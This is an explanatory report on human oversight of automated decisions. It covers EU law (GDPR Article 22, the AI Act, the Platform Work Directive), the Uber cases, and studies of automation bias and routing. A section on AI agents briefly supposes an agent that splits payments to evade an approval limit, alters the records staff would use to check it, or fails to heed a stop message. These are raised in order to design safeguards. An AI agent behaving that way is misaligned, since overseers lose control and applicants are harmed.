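In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber maintained that its staff had taken the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. A company that says its staff took a decision therefore needs evidence of what they did.

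The court ruled on the same day in a case against another ride-hailing company, Ola. According to the AP's summary of these rulings, the effects on drivers were significant because the automated decisions influenced how much work they got, and so their income, or involved serious accusations that could lead to them losing their taxi licence. It also mattered that the drivers faced a series of decisions, each with financial consequences.

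On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a fine of EUR 824,990,000 in its own case against Uber, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026) that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and made the deactivation permanent if low ratings persisted. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions.

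The AP found no reviewer, so it did not have to judge whether a reviewer had done enough. The French authority, CNIL, cooperated in the investigation, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber disputes this in part. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber as saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber says it ended the practices years ago. Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the EDPB noted that there was no final court decision.

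The case may give regulators and courts little guidance on what separates a rubber stamp from a human decision, although IO+ expects them to look to it for that. For permanent deactivations, the parties disagree about whether a person took part at all, which is a question of fact. For temporary ones, Uber argues that they were brief, which bears on whether the effect was significant, not on who decided. The number of drivers matters mainly for the size of the fine. The 2023 ruling is more useful to an organisation that has reviewers and wants to know whether their work is enough to make the decision a human one.

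### Proposed changes and the next investigation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to PPC Land, the new text would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an organisation may take a decision by automated means alone even if a human could have taken it.

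This would mainly help organisations that rely on the contract exception. A lender could argue that automation is necessary for its loan contracts without first showing that its staff could not do the work. But the proposal concerns when an organisation may decide without human involvement, so a lender that claimed a person was involved would still have to show that the person did something meaningful. In August 2026, PPC Land still described the text as a proposal, and Privacy Track's guide of 3 December sets out Article 22 in its existing form.

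Meanwhile, regulators are preparing to enforce the existing article. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement action for 2027. National authorities that choose to take part will examine tools that screen candidates, and look at the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and people's right of access to their data. The ICO's findings suggest that they should pay particular attention to rejected candidates.

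### Building and staffing a system for oversight

The AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The model in the benefits office would therefore be high-risk unless it qualified for one of the Act's exemptions, such as the one for preparatory tasks.

Article 14, as the EU adopted it in 2024, is about the design of the system. The provider has to develop it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some of the necessary measures may be part of the software, and the provider may leave others for the deployer to carry out. The people in charge must be able to:

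- understand the system's capabilities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The Act qualifies this list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs the same controls. The provider has to make all this possible but cannot make anyone do it. An on-screen warning about automation bias may help a reviewer remain aware of the problem, but the reviewer may still accept every recommendation.

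Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the benefits office. The office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. If the office assigns oversight to an untrained temporary worker, it breaks Article 26, even though the provider may have complied with Article 14 by supplying an excellent override function.

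Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to find particular faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Where this requirement would be disproportionate, EU or national law can lift it for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities. The exception is large because these authorities have some of the strongest reasons to use the technology, and a wrong match can lead to an arrest.

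None of these obligations applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly beforehand, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as deciding on benefits or recruiting staff, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

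As a rule, the Act will apply to systems on the market or in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider that has lawfully put one unit of a model on the market in time can go on selling units with the same design. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The benefits office could therefore go on using an unchanged model for more than three and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 applied to it, although Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout.

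### Stricter rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 combines the two kinds of rule for companies such as Uber and food-delivery apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does the worker equivalent harm. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exception for contracts or consent. A platform could not defend an automated suspension on the grounds that it lasted only a few hours. But the directive does not say how much the human must do, which leaves open whether a token reviewer who just clicks "suspend" would be enough.

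The directive also requires platforms to have enough people to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how decisions that its systems take or support affect workers, and it must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, or that individual decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps such as changing the system or no longer using it. Workers can also ask for a review after a decision.

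### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose the benefits office lets its computer send out every letter granting or refusing benefits while a trained supervisor watches the results. The supervisor understands the model's weaknesses and can reverse any decision or stop the system. Once Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act apply, this arrangement might satisfy both, because neither generally requires a person to decide each case. But because no person took any of the week's 1,000 decisions, they are solely automated under the GDPR, and the office needs a law that authorises them.

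The opposite can happen at a football ground. Suppose a club may lawfully use facial recognition to find supporters it has banned. The system reports that a man matches a banned supporter. A steward compares the two photographs, questions the man, checks the list of bans and turns him away. The steward considered the evidence and had the authority to let him in, so a person took the decision. The club would still break the AI Act's rule on biometric identification, because no second person confirmed the match.

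The two tests also require different evidence. An inspector checking compliance with the AI Act could learn a great deal from the provider's instructions, the on-screen controls and the office's training records. To apply Article 22, the inspector has to know how the reviewer handled individual applications. If a well-trained reviewer with full authority approves 40 files without opening them, the computer has taken those 40 decisions, however well designed the system is.

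## Choosing which decisions reach a person, and when

The benefits office can give a person a real part in all 1,000 of its weekly decisions or only in some of them. That person can act before the letter goes out, while the system is running, or after the applicant has received the result. The office has only 150 hours of staff time, so reviewing easy applications leaves less time for hard ones. Before dividing up those hours, the office should find out whether its reviewers improve the model's decisions.

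### Whether a person improves the result

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested the common assumption that a person and a computer do better together than either would alone. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured how well people and AI performed separately and together.

On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The results were worse for tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as a benefits reviewer does, than for tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image.

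The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

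Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and again did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from the small minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked only small samples of their agents' work by hand.

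The shortfall can be large. In a medical trial described by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 74 per cent without GPT-4, which is now well out of date, and 76 per cent with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Suppose the benefits office tested its reviewers without the model and found that they decided 90 per cent of applications correctly. The model gets 94 per cent right, so these experiments suggest that a reviewer who checks every recommendation would probably make the results worse. The law may still require the office to use reviewers. In that case, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, comparing reviewers who use the model with reviewers working alone can be more useful than comparing them with the model alone. The experiments also provide little evidence on whether wrongly refusing an applicant is worse than wrongly paying one.

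These results can also be read in reviewers' favour. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 study, the AI gave advice and a person then made the final decision. Very few experiments divided the work between them in advance. In the 2026 study, combinations with some division of labour did better, though the researchers warn that other features of those experiments might explain this. The office could likewise send reviewers only the kinds of application on which they do better than the model.

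Reviewers may also improve if they find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers in the 2024 study, found tentative evidence that combined human–AI results were better when people received this feedback. Most experiments did not provide it, so the averages may underestimate reviewers who do the same job for years.

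### Before, during or after

The EDPS considers oversight most consequential while a system is running, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. Its example of review coming too late is a system that picks out people for the police to arrest and search. Officers may release a suspect as soon as a person has looked at the case, but by then the suspect has already been arrested.

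A benefits refusal is similar. An applicant with no savings may miss a rent payment before anyone reviews the decision, and a later correction will not undo an eviction. A wrong grant is easier to reverse, although the applicant may have to repay money they have already spent. The office might therefore hold refusals until a reviewer has decided them, but pay grants at once and check some of them afterwards. These checks could correct mistakes, but the grants would still not legally count as human decisions.

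Prior review has a drawback too, because applicants wait longer. If the reviewers fall three weeks behind, even an eligible applicant whose case gets a careful review goes three weeks without money. The office could make provisional payments in the meantime, but it might have to recover some of them.

Monitoring during operation can catch problems that aren't visible in any single file, such as a sudden rise in refusals, but only if the supervisor has enough time to understand the problem and act. This is much more realistic in an office that sends its letters overnight than in a car about to crash.

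### Routing by confidence, stakes and outcome

Routing is the rule that sends some cases to a person and lets the system decide the others. The office could base this rule on the model's confidence, on what is at stake for the applicant, or on whether the system recommends refusal.

Many models produce a confidence score with each output. The office could send a reviewer every application on which the model is less than 90 per cent confident, or the 300 with the lowest scores. This is the most direct way to look for errors, if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

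Routing by stakes sends reviewers the applications where a mistake would do the most damage, such as those from people with young children and no other income. The model may be right about nearly all of these, in which case reviewers would find fewer errors per hour, but each error would matter more.

The office could also send every recommended refusal to a reviewer, which is where applicants most want human review. But reviewers would miss the applications that the system wrongly recommended granting, and they could only change refusals into grants. An office judged on its spending might come to see every override as a cost.

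The office can combine these rules, for example by sending reviewers all refusals above a certain amount and any application on which the model is unsure. It can also add triggers that do not depend on the model's confidence. The EDPS suggests that a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with what an applicant has declared, or when there are signs of hardship the applicant has not documented.

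### What routing does to the reviewers' time

Suppose the office finds a rule that selects 300 applications containing 45 of the week's 60 wrong recommendations. The reviewers now have 30 minutes for each application instead of nine. Suppose the extra time also raises their hit rate, the share of wrong recommendations they correct, from 30 to 70 per cent. Both rates are assumptions, and a real office would have to measure its own.

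| | Review all 1,000 | Route 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each reviewed application | 9 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Wrong recommendations among them | 60 | 45 |
| Assumed hit rate | 30% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 18 | about 31 |
| Errors seen but missed | 42 | about 14 |
| Errors nobody sees | 0 | 15 |

Routing catches about 13 more errors a week with the same staff. It also reduces the number of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly change. If they wrongly changed 2 per cent of the correct recommendations they saw, reviewing everything would add about 19 errors while catching 18, so 150 hours of review would leave the office with 61 wrong decisions instead of 60. With routing, the reviewers would see only 255 correct recommendations and wrongly change about five, leaving about 34 wrong decisions.

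Routing helps only if reviewers use the extra time well. If reviewers with half an hour still caught only 30 per cent of the errors in the cases they reviewed, they would catch 13 or 14 a week, fewer than if they had reviewed everything. For routing to catch more errors in this example, they would have to catch more than 40 per cent.

But 15 applicants receive a wrong decision that no reviewer had a chance to correct, and the other 700 decisions count in law as solely automated, so the office needs legal authority for them. Having somebody look at each of the 700 for two minutes would probably not solve the legal problem, because so short a look at a benefits claim is unlikely to count as meaningful. It would also take over 23 hours a week and reduce the time for each routed application to about 25 minutes.

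The alternative is to hire more people. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,000 applications would take 500 hours a week, or about 17 reviewers instead of five. At the same 70 per cent hit rate, they would catch 42 of the 60 errors, but at a 2 per cent false override rate they would again introduce about 19 new ones. An office that has no legal authority to automate may have to pay for the extra reviewers, or take fewer applications from the model and accept more delay.

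### When the confidence score is wrong

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Nine in ten recommendations scored at 90 per cent should be correct. If only seven in ten are, the model is overconfident, and an office that reviews only recommendations scored below 90 per cent will let too many errors through.

This is fairly easy to fix if the model is overconfident to the same degree everywhere. The office can raise its threshold, or send the 300 applications with the lowest scores to a person. The scores are too high, but they still rank the applications in the right order.

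The problem is much harder to fix when the model is confident about the cases it gets wrong. Suppose the model learned from records that included few seasonal workers, and it treats a good summer's wages as a year-round income. It might recommend refusing these workers with 97 per cent confidence and be wrong a third of the time. Raising the confidence threshold would not send these cases to a reviewer until it sent nearly all the others too. The errors would also keep falling on the same group, and reviewers would have no reason to suspect it because they would never see those applications.

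At worst, the score is unrelated to which recommendations are wrong. The 300 routed applications would then contain about 18 errors, as a random selection would, and the reviewers would catch about 13 of them, fewer than the 18 they would catch by reviewing every application for nine minutes. On these assumptions, routing catches more errors than reviewing everything only if the routed applications include at least 26 of the 60 errors.

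The EDPS warns that automated systems often fail to detect when a case is beyond their abilities. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built in a way to hand the case to a person. The EDPS describes an AI symptom checker from Babylon Health, which a National Health Service practice in England offered to patients. In 2018 the health regulator raised concerns that the checker had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks. If the software classes serious symptoms as harmless, it may not direct the patient to a doctor, and even a good doctor would then have no chance to catch the error.

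The office therefore needs to know what is in the 700 applications it does not route to reviewers. The simplest way to find out is to send reviewers a small random sample of them each week, along with the cases the rule selects.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that routing can work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

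Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard screening. According to Sánchez, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and did 44 per cent less reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due. This rate matters because screening can find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The AI arrangement detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms.

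Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI, 82 instead of 93. That difference could easily be chance, since the trial's margin of uncertainty runs from about a third fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI would not be more than 20 per cent higher, and the results just meet that standard. This is still impressive for an arrangement that saved nearly half the reading work.

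A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, and the software only decided which ones got a second reader, so the trial does not show that software can safely settle cases alone. If the benefits office copied this design, a reviewer would check each of the 1,000 applications, and a second reviewer would check 300 of them. The present staff would have just under seven minutes per check.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of routing from that of the marks on the images. Radiologists may have found some of the extra cancers because the software showed them where to look.

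The routing rule can also leave cancers with only one reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography model on past screenings. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 per cent. But both versions gave it to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers, so more than half of these would have had a single reader under the Swedish rule. Some of those tumours may not have been visible yet. The comparison also shows that a software update can change which cases get extra attention, so an organisation should retest its routing rule after each update.

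The results may not carry over to other screening programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the increase in detected cancers comes from one randomised trial in one country with one AI system. It also pooled studies that scored how well such software ranks mammograms, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was about 0.89, but a new programme could expect anything from 0.73 to 0.96, so it should test the software on its own patients first. Sánchez adds that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

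A benefits office would have more trouble finding out whether its rule worked. A missed cancer is usually found later, so the Swedish researchers could wait two years and count the missed cases. But someone wrongly refused a benefit may just give up, in which case the office might not learn of the mistake.

### Which actions of an AI agent need approval

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions. Suppose the benefits office replaces its model with an agent that handles each application from start to finish. The agent reads the file, emails the employer to confirm the applicant's wages, corrects the recorded income, closes any older claim, and then pays or refuses the benefit.

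A reviewer now has several steps to check instead of a single recommendation. If the employer replies about a different person with the same name and the agent records the wrong wages, a reviewer who sees only the final refusal will find a file that supports it. The office therefore has to decide at which points in the process a person should step in.

Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means for the future*, a law firm's guide to the British rules, makes clear that the legal test for decisions made by AI agents is the same as for any other system. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* notes that organisations may build such decisions into agents as they try to automate more complex tasks quickly. Richard Nevinson of the ICO has said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Stan's *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (2026).

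How to comply is less settled. From 8 October to 20 November 2026, the ICO asked organisations for evidence of how they handle personal information when they use agents. In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo (2026) counted 30 requests, five of them about automated decisions. One is about how keeping logs can support lawful decisions that an agent makes in several stages, and another is about summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did and whose data it used. The ICO conceded that policy alone could not solve many of the problems. The call for evidence is not binding, but the answers will inform the planned statutory code, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026).

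A good log would let the office trace the wrong wages back to the employer's email, but it would not stop the refusal from going out. Stopping it requires the agent to wait for a person's approval before certain actions.

The clearest candidates for human approval are actions that nobody can undo, such as permanently deleting a record. Similarly, if an AI agent sends an employer an email that reveals a worker's benefit application, nobody can take that information back. The agent can read the file and draft the email without approval, because a person can still discard the draft.

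A person should also review expensive actions, such as paying several years of arrears at once. The limit that triggers a review should apply to the total, not to each payment. Otherwise, an agent that needs approval for anything over €5,000 could pay out €10,000 in five payments of €2,000 without anyone seeing them.

The third reason to require approval is that an action affects people outside the office. The applicant has asked the office to handle their claim, but an employer, landlord or former partner has not. These people may also not know that an agent is acting, so they would find it hard to notice a mistake.

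The office can often make approval unnecessary by changing what the agent can do. It could hold each payment for a day so staff can cancel it, or make the agent archive records instead of deleting them. If the agent never needs to contact landlords, it should not have access to their addresses.

### Why people approve requests by habit

Requiring approval for everything can make reviewers less careful. Suppose the agent needs approval four times per application. That is 4,000 requests a week, or 800 for each of the five reviewers, who have two and a quarter minutes for each one. If 1 per cent of the requests are wrong, a reviewer will see about 99 good requests for every bad one. After a few weeks of approving nearly every request, reviewers will feel that reading them is a waste of time.

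The EDPS cites aviation research which found that people under time pressure are especially prone to automation bias, meaning that they accept a computer's solution without looking for evidence against it. It also warns that relying on people to catch a system's mistakes can tire them out. An agent adds to the pressure because its work stops until somebody answers, and other requests can build up while a reviewer spends ten minutes on one.

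If the office required approval only for actions that are irreversible or expensive, or that affect outsiders, it might have 300 requests a week instead of 4,000. Reviewers would have half an hour for each, the same as for the routed applications. They could open the file, compare the employer's reply with the applicant's details, and notice that the date of birth is wrong. The office would also need to check that it isn't sending reviewers too little, since a list of actions needing approval that made sense in January may leave out something the agent has learned to do by June.

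Bundling requests reduces clicks but not reading. Reviewers who approve 50 emails with one button have reviewed them only if they had time to read all 50.

### What a usable stop function needs

Approval covers only actions that somebody foresaw. For other actions, the office needs a way to stop the agent that includes more than a stop button on the screen.

Somebody first has to notice a problem and be able to act in time. The EDPS observes that many systems favour automation over manual control, with interfaces that are slow or unclear in an emergency. It gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic stabiliser control sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots with too little training and information hesitated or struggled to override it, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The office's staff will have more time than a pilot, but they too need to practise stopping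 the system before they need to do so in earnest.

The stop must also work without the agent's cooperation. The agent might misinterpret a message telling it to stop, or read it too late, so cutting off its access to the payment system and the office's email is more reliable. The stop also has to cover payments already in the queue and any other agents to which the agent has passed work.

Stopping the agent halfway can itself cause harm. If it has closed an applicant's old claim but not yet opened the new one, the applicant is left with no benefit. The office should group such steps so that the system either completes both or reverses the first. It also needs a record of every file the agent has worked on, so that staff can find the affected applicants and correct their cases. Rijo reports that the ICO is interested in logs that nobody can secretly alter. Such logs are relevant here because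 the agent may have changed the records that staff would use to check its work.

The EDPS also recommends safeguards that halt a system or change its actions when it faces conditions it can't handle. For example, the agent could stop automatically if its refusals doubled overnight or if it tried to contact an unusual number of employers. This would help at night, when nobody is monitoring it.

Finally, the office has to be able to manage without the agent for a while. If stopping it leaves 1,000 people a week without a decision, a supervisor with doubts will be tempted to let it run until the evidence is overwhelming. A plan for paying the most urgent claims by hand makes it much easier to stop the agent early.

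## Giving the reviewer what an independent judgement needs

The benefits office has to decide what a reviewer sees on the screen and in what order. Putting the model's recommendation at the top gives the reviewer the quickest summary of the case, but it also makes a wrong recommendation harder to notice.

### How a recommendation changes what the reviewer looks for

A reviewer who opens a file without a recommendation has to work out whether the applicant is eligible. They check income, residence and household, because they don't yet know which will matter. If the screen opens with "Refuse: income too high", they are more likely to ask whether anything is wrong with that refusal. They go straight to the income figure, see that it is above the limit, and may stop without opening the applicant's letter. They also have an incentive to agree, because that closes the file and disagreeing usually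 means more work.

RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes an eye-tracking study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that, with AI support, they looked longer at the areas the software had flagged and less at the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately, with no clear change in reading time. This narrower focus helps when the software flags the right areas.

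Using AI can impair a reader's judgement when the software misses something. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and the same cases with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the software had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

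They also looked at these images slightly less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, but this change was small compared with the drop in sensitivity. So some readers probably looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. This was a small pilot study, and the AI round always came second, but it suggests that a benefits screen with no warning about residence could lead reviewers to pass over a visible residence problem.

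### Facts the system did not use

A reviewer who sees only the figures the model used can do little more than repeat its calculation. They might weigh the figures better, but they can't discover that one of them is wrong.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some had no AI, while others had advice from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The professionals saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic model, along with a breakdown of how each fact had affected the applicant's grade.

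The researchers told the professionals using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These professionals still followed its advice as often as others followed the fair model's, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. No participant had a CV or reference that might have given them a reason to prefer the other applicant, so the experiment doesn't show whether such material would have helped.

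The benefits office should therefore give reviewers the original documents and the applicant's own account, as well as the model's summary of them. Reviewers also need a way to ask the applicant or employer for a missing fact.

### How often people accept wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

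| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, not with unaided reading, so part of the gap may exist because right advice helped. Sánchez also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and wrong unusually often. In a more recent study in Milan, readers followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

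Advice from language models has a similar effect, even on doctors who have learned about its weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training, which included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

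The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. That is an average over all six cases, so the loss on the three altered ones was presumably about twice as large. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little here because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

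In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. Without AI, participants showed no clear racial preference. When a simulated AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates about 90 per cent of the time. When it recommended only the Asian, Black or Hispanic candidates, participants favoured them about as strongly. When the AI's bias was milder, at levels the researchers had measured in real models, participants' choices showed almost exactly the same bias. Some participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still influenced by them.

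This experiment probably overstates how easily a recruiter would accept a bad recommendation. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and they lost nothing by following the AI when the candidates were equally good. But the use of equally good candidates also makes the result worrying for close cases, where a reviewer has no strong reason to disagree and a biased system can determine the outcome every time.

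People who look for candidates themselves may do better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters searching by hand produced lists fairer to both sexes than the AI's. The more the recruiters deliberated, the fairer the results were.

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed most of them, but its advice did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. Reviewers need help telling good recommendations from bad ones, because a screen that only made them more suspicious could make their decisions worse.

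### When explanations help

The EDPS recommends that systems give a clear rationale so that operators can evaluate the logic behind a decision. But explanations can also increase trust in wrong advice, as Green warned.

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Experts had scored each drug from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best. The clinicians' choices averaged 0.357 without a recommendation and 0.384 with a correct one, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong recommendations lowered the average to 0.299.

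Some recommendations came with a simple explanation that listed four features of the patient's history behind the prediction. When the recommendation was wrong, clinicians who saw this list scored 0.262, clearly worse than with no recommendation. With a wrong recommendation and no explanation, they scored 0.298. The list therefore failed to protect clinicians from wrong recommendations, but the difference between the two scores could be chance, so there is only weak evidence that the list made their decisions worse. Clinicians were also as confident with these misleading explanations as with no recommendation, so their confidence was no sign that something was wrong.

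A list of features shows the clinician what information the model used, but not whether its conclusion is right. An explanation of the model's reasoning gives the clinician more to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked alone. Others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step account of how it reached its answer.

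Radiologists who saw the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. The other two formats did not clearly improve accuracy. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned in steps, but the radiologists' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though that left out many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

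Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. Their figures on wrong diagnoses support this only weakly. Radiologists accepted about 30 per cent of the wrong diagnoses that came with such reasoning, and between 25 and 31 per cent of those that came with little or no explanation. Some of the benefit may have come from radiologists accepting correct advice more readily.

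An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can check it against another source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. For example, a benefits reviewer can't verify "Income too high", but if the explanation is "Income of €2,200, from payments on 2 and 30 April", they can open the bank statement and ask what each payment was for.

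### Judging the case before seeing the output

The office could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The reviewer then has to examine the whole file without the recommendation to guide their attention. The office also gets a record of whether the recommendation changed the reviewer's mind.

The accuracy results so far don't favour having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a customised GPT-4 with 70 American physicians. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75 per cent. On the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI's analysis first was clearly better, by about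 nine points.

The AI scored 87 per cent alone, so following it was usually a good idea. The researchers did not insert errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is better for catching them. Among the physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8 per cent. An office that relies on reviewers to catch the model's mistakes has more reason to make them judge before seeing its output than an office that only wants the best average result.

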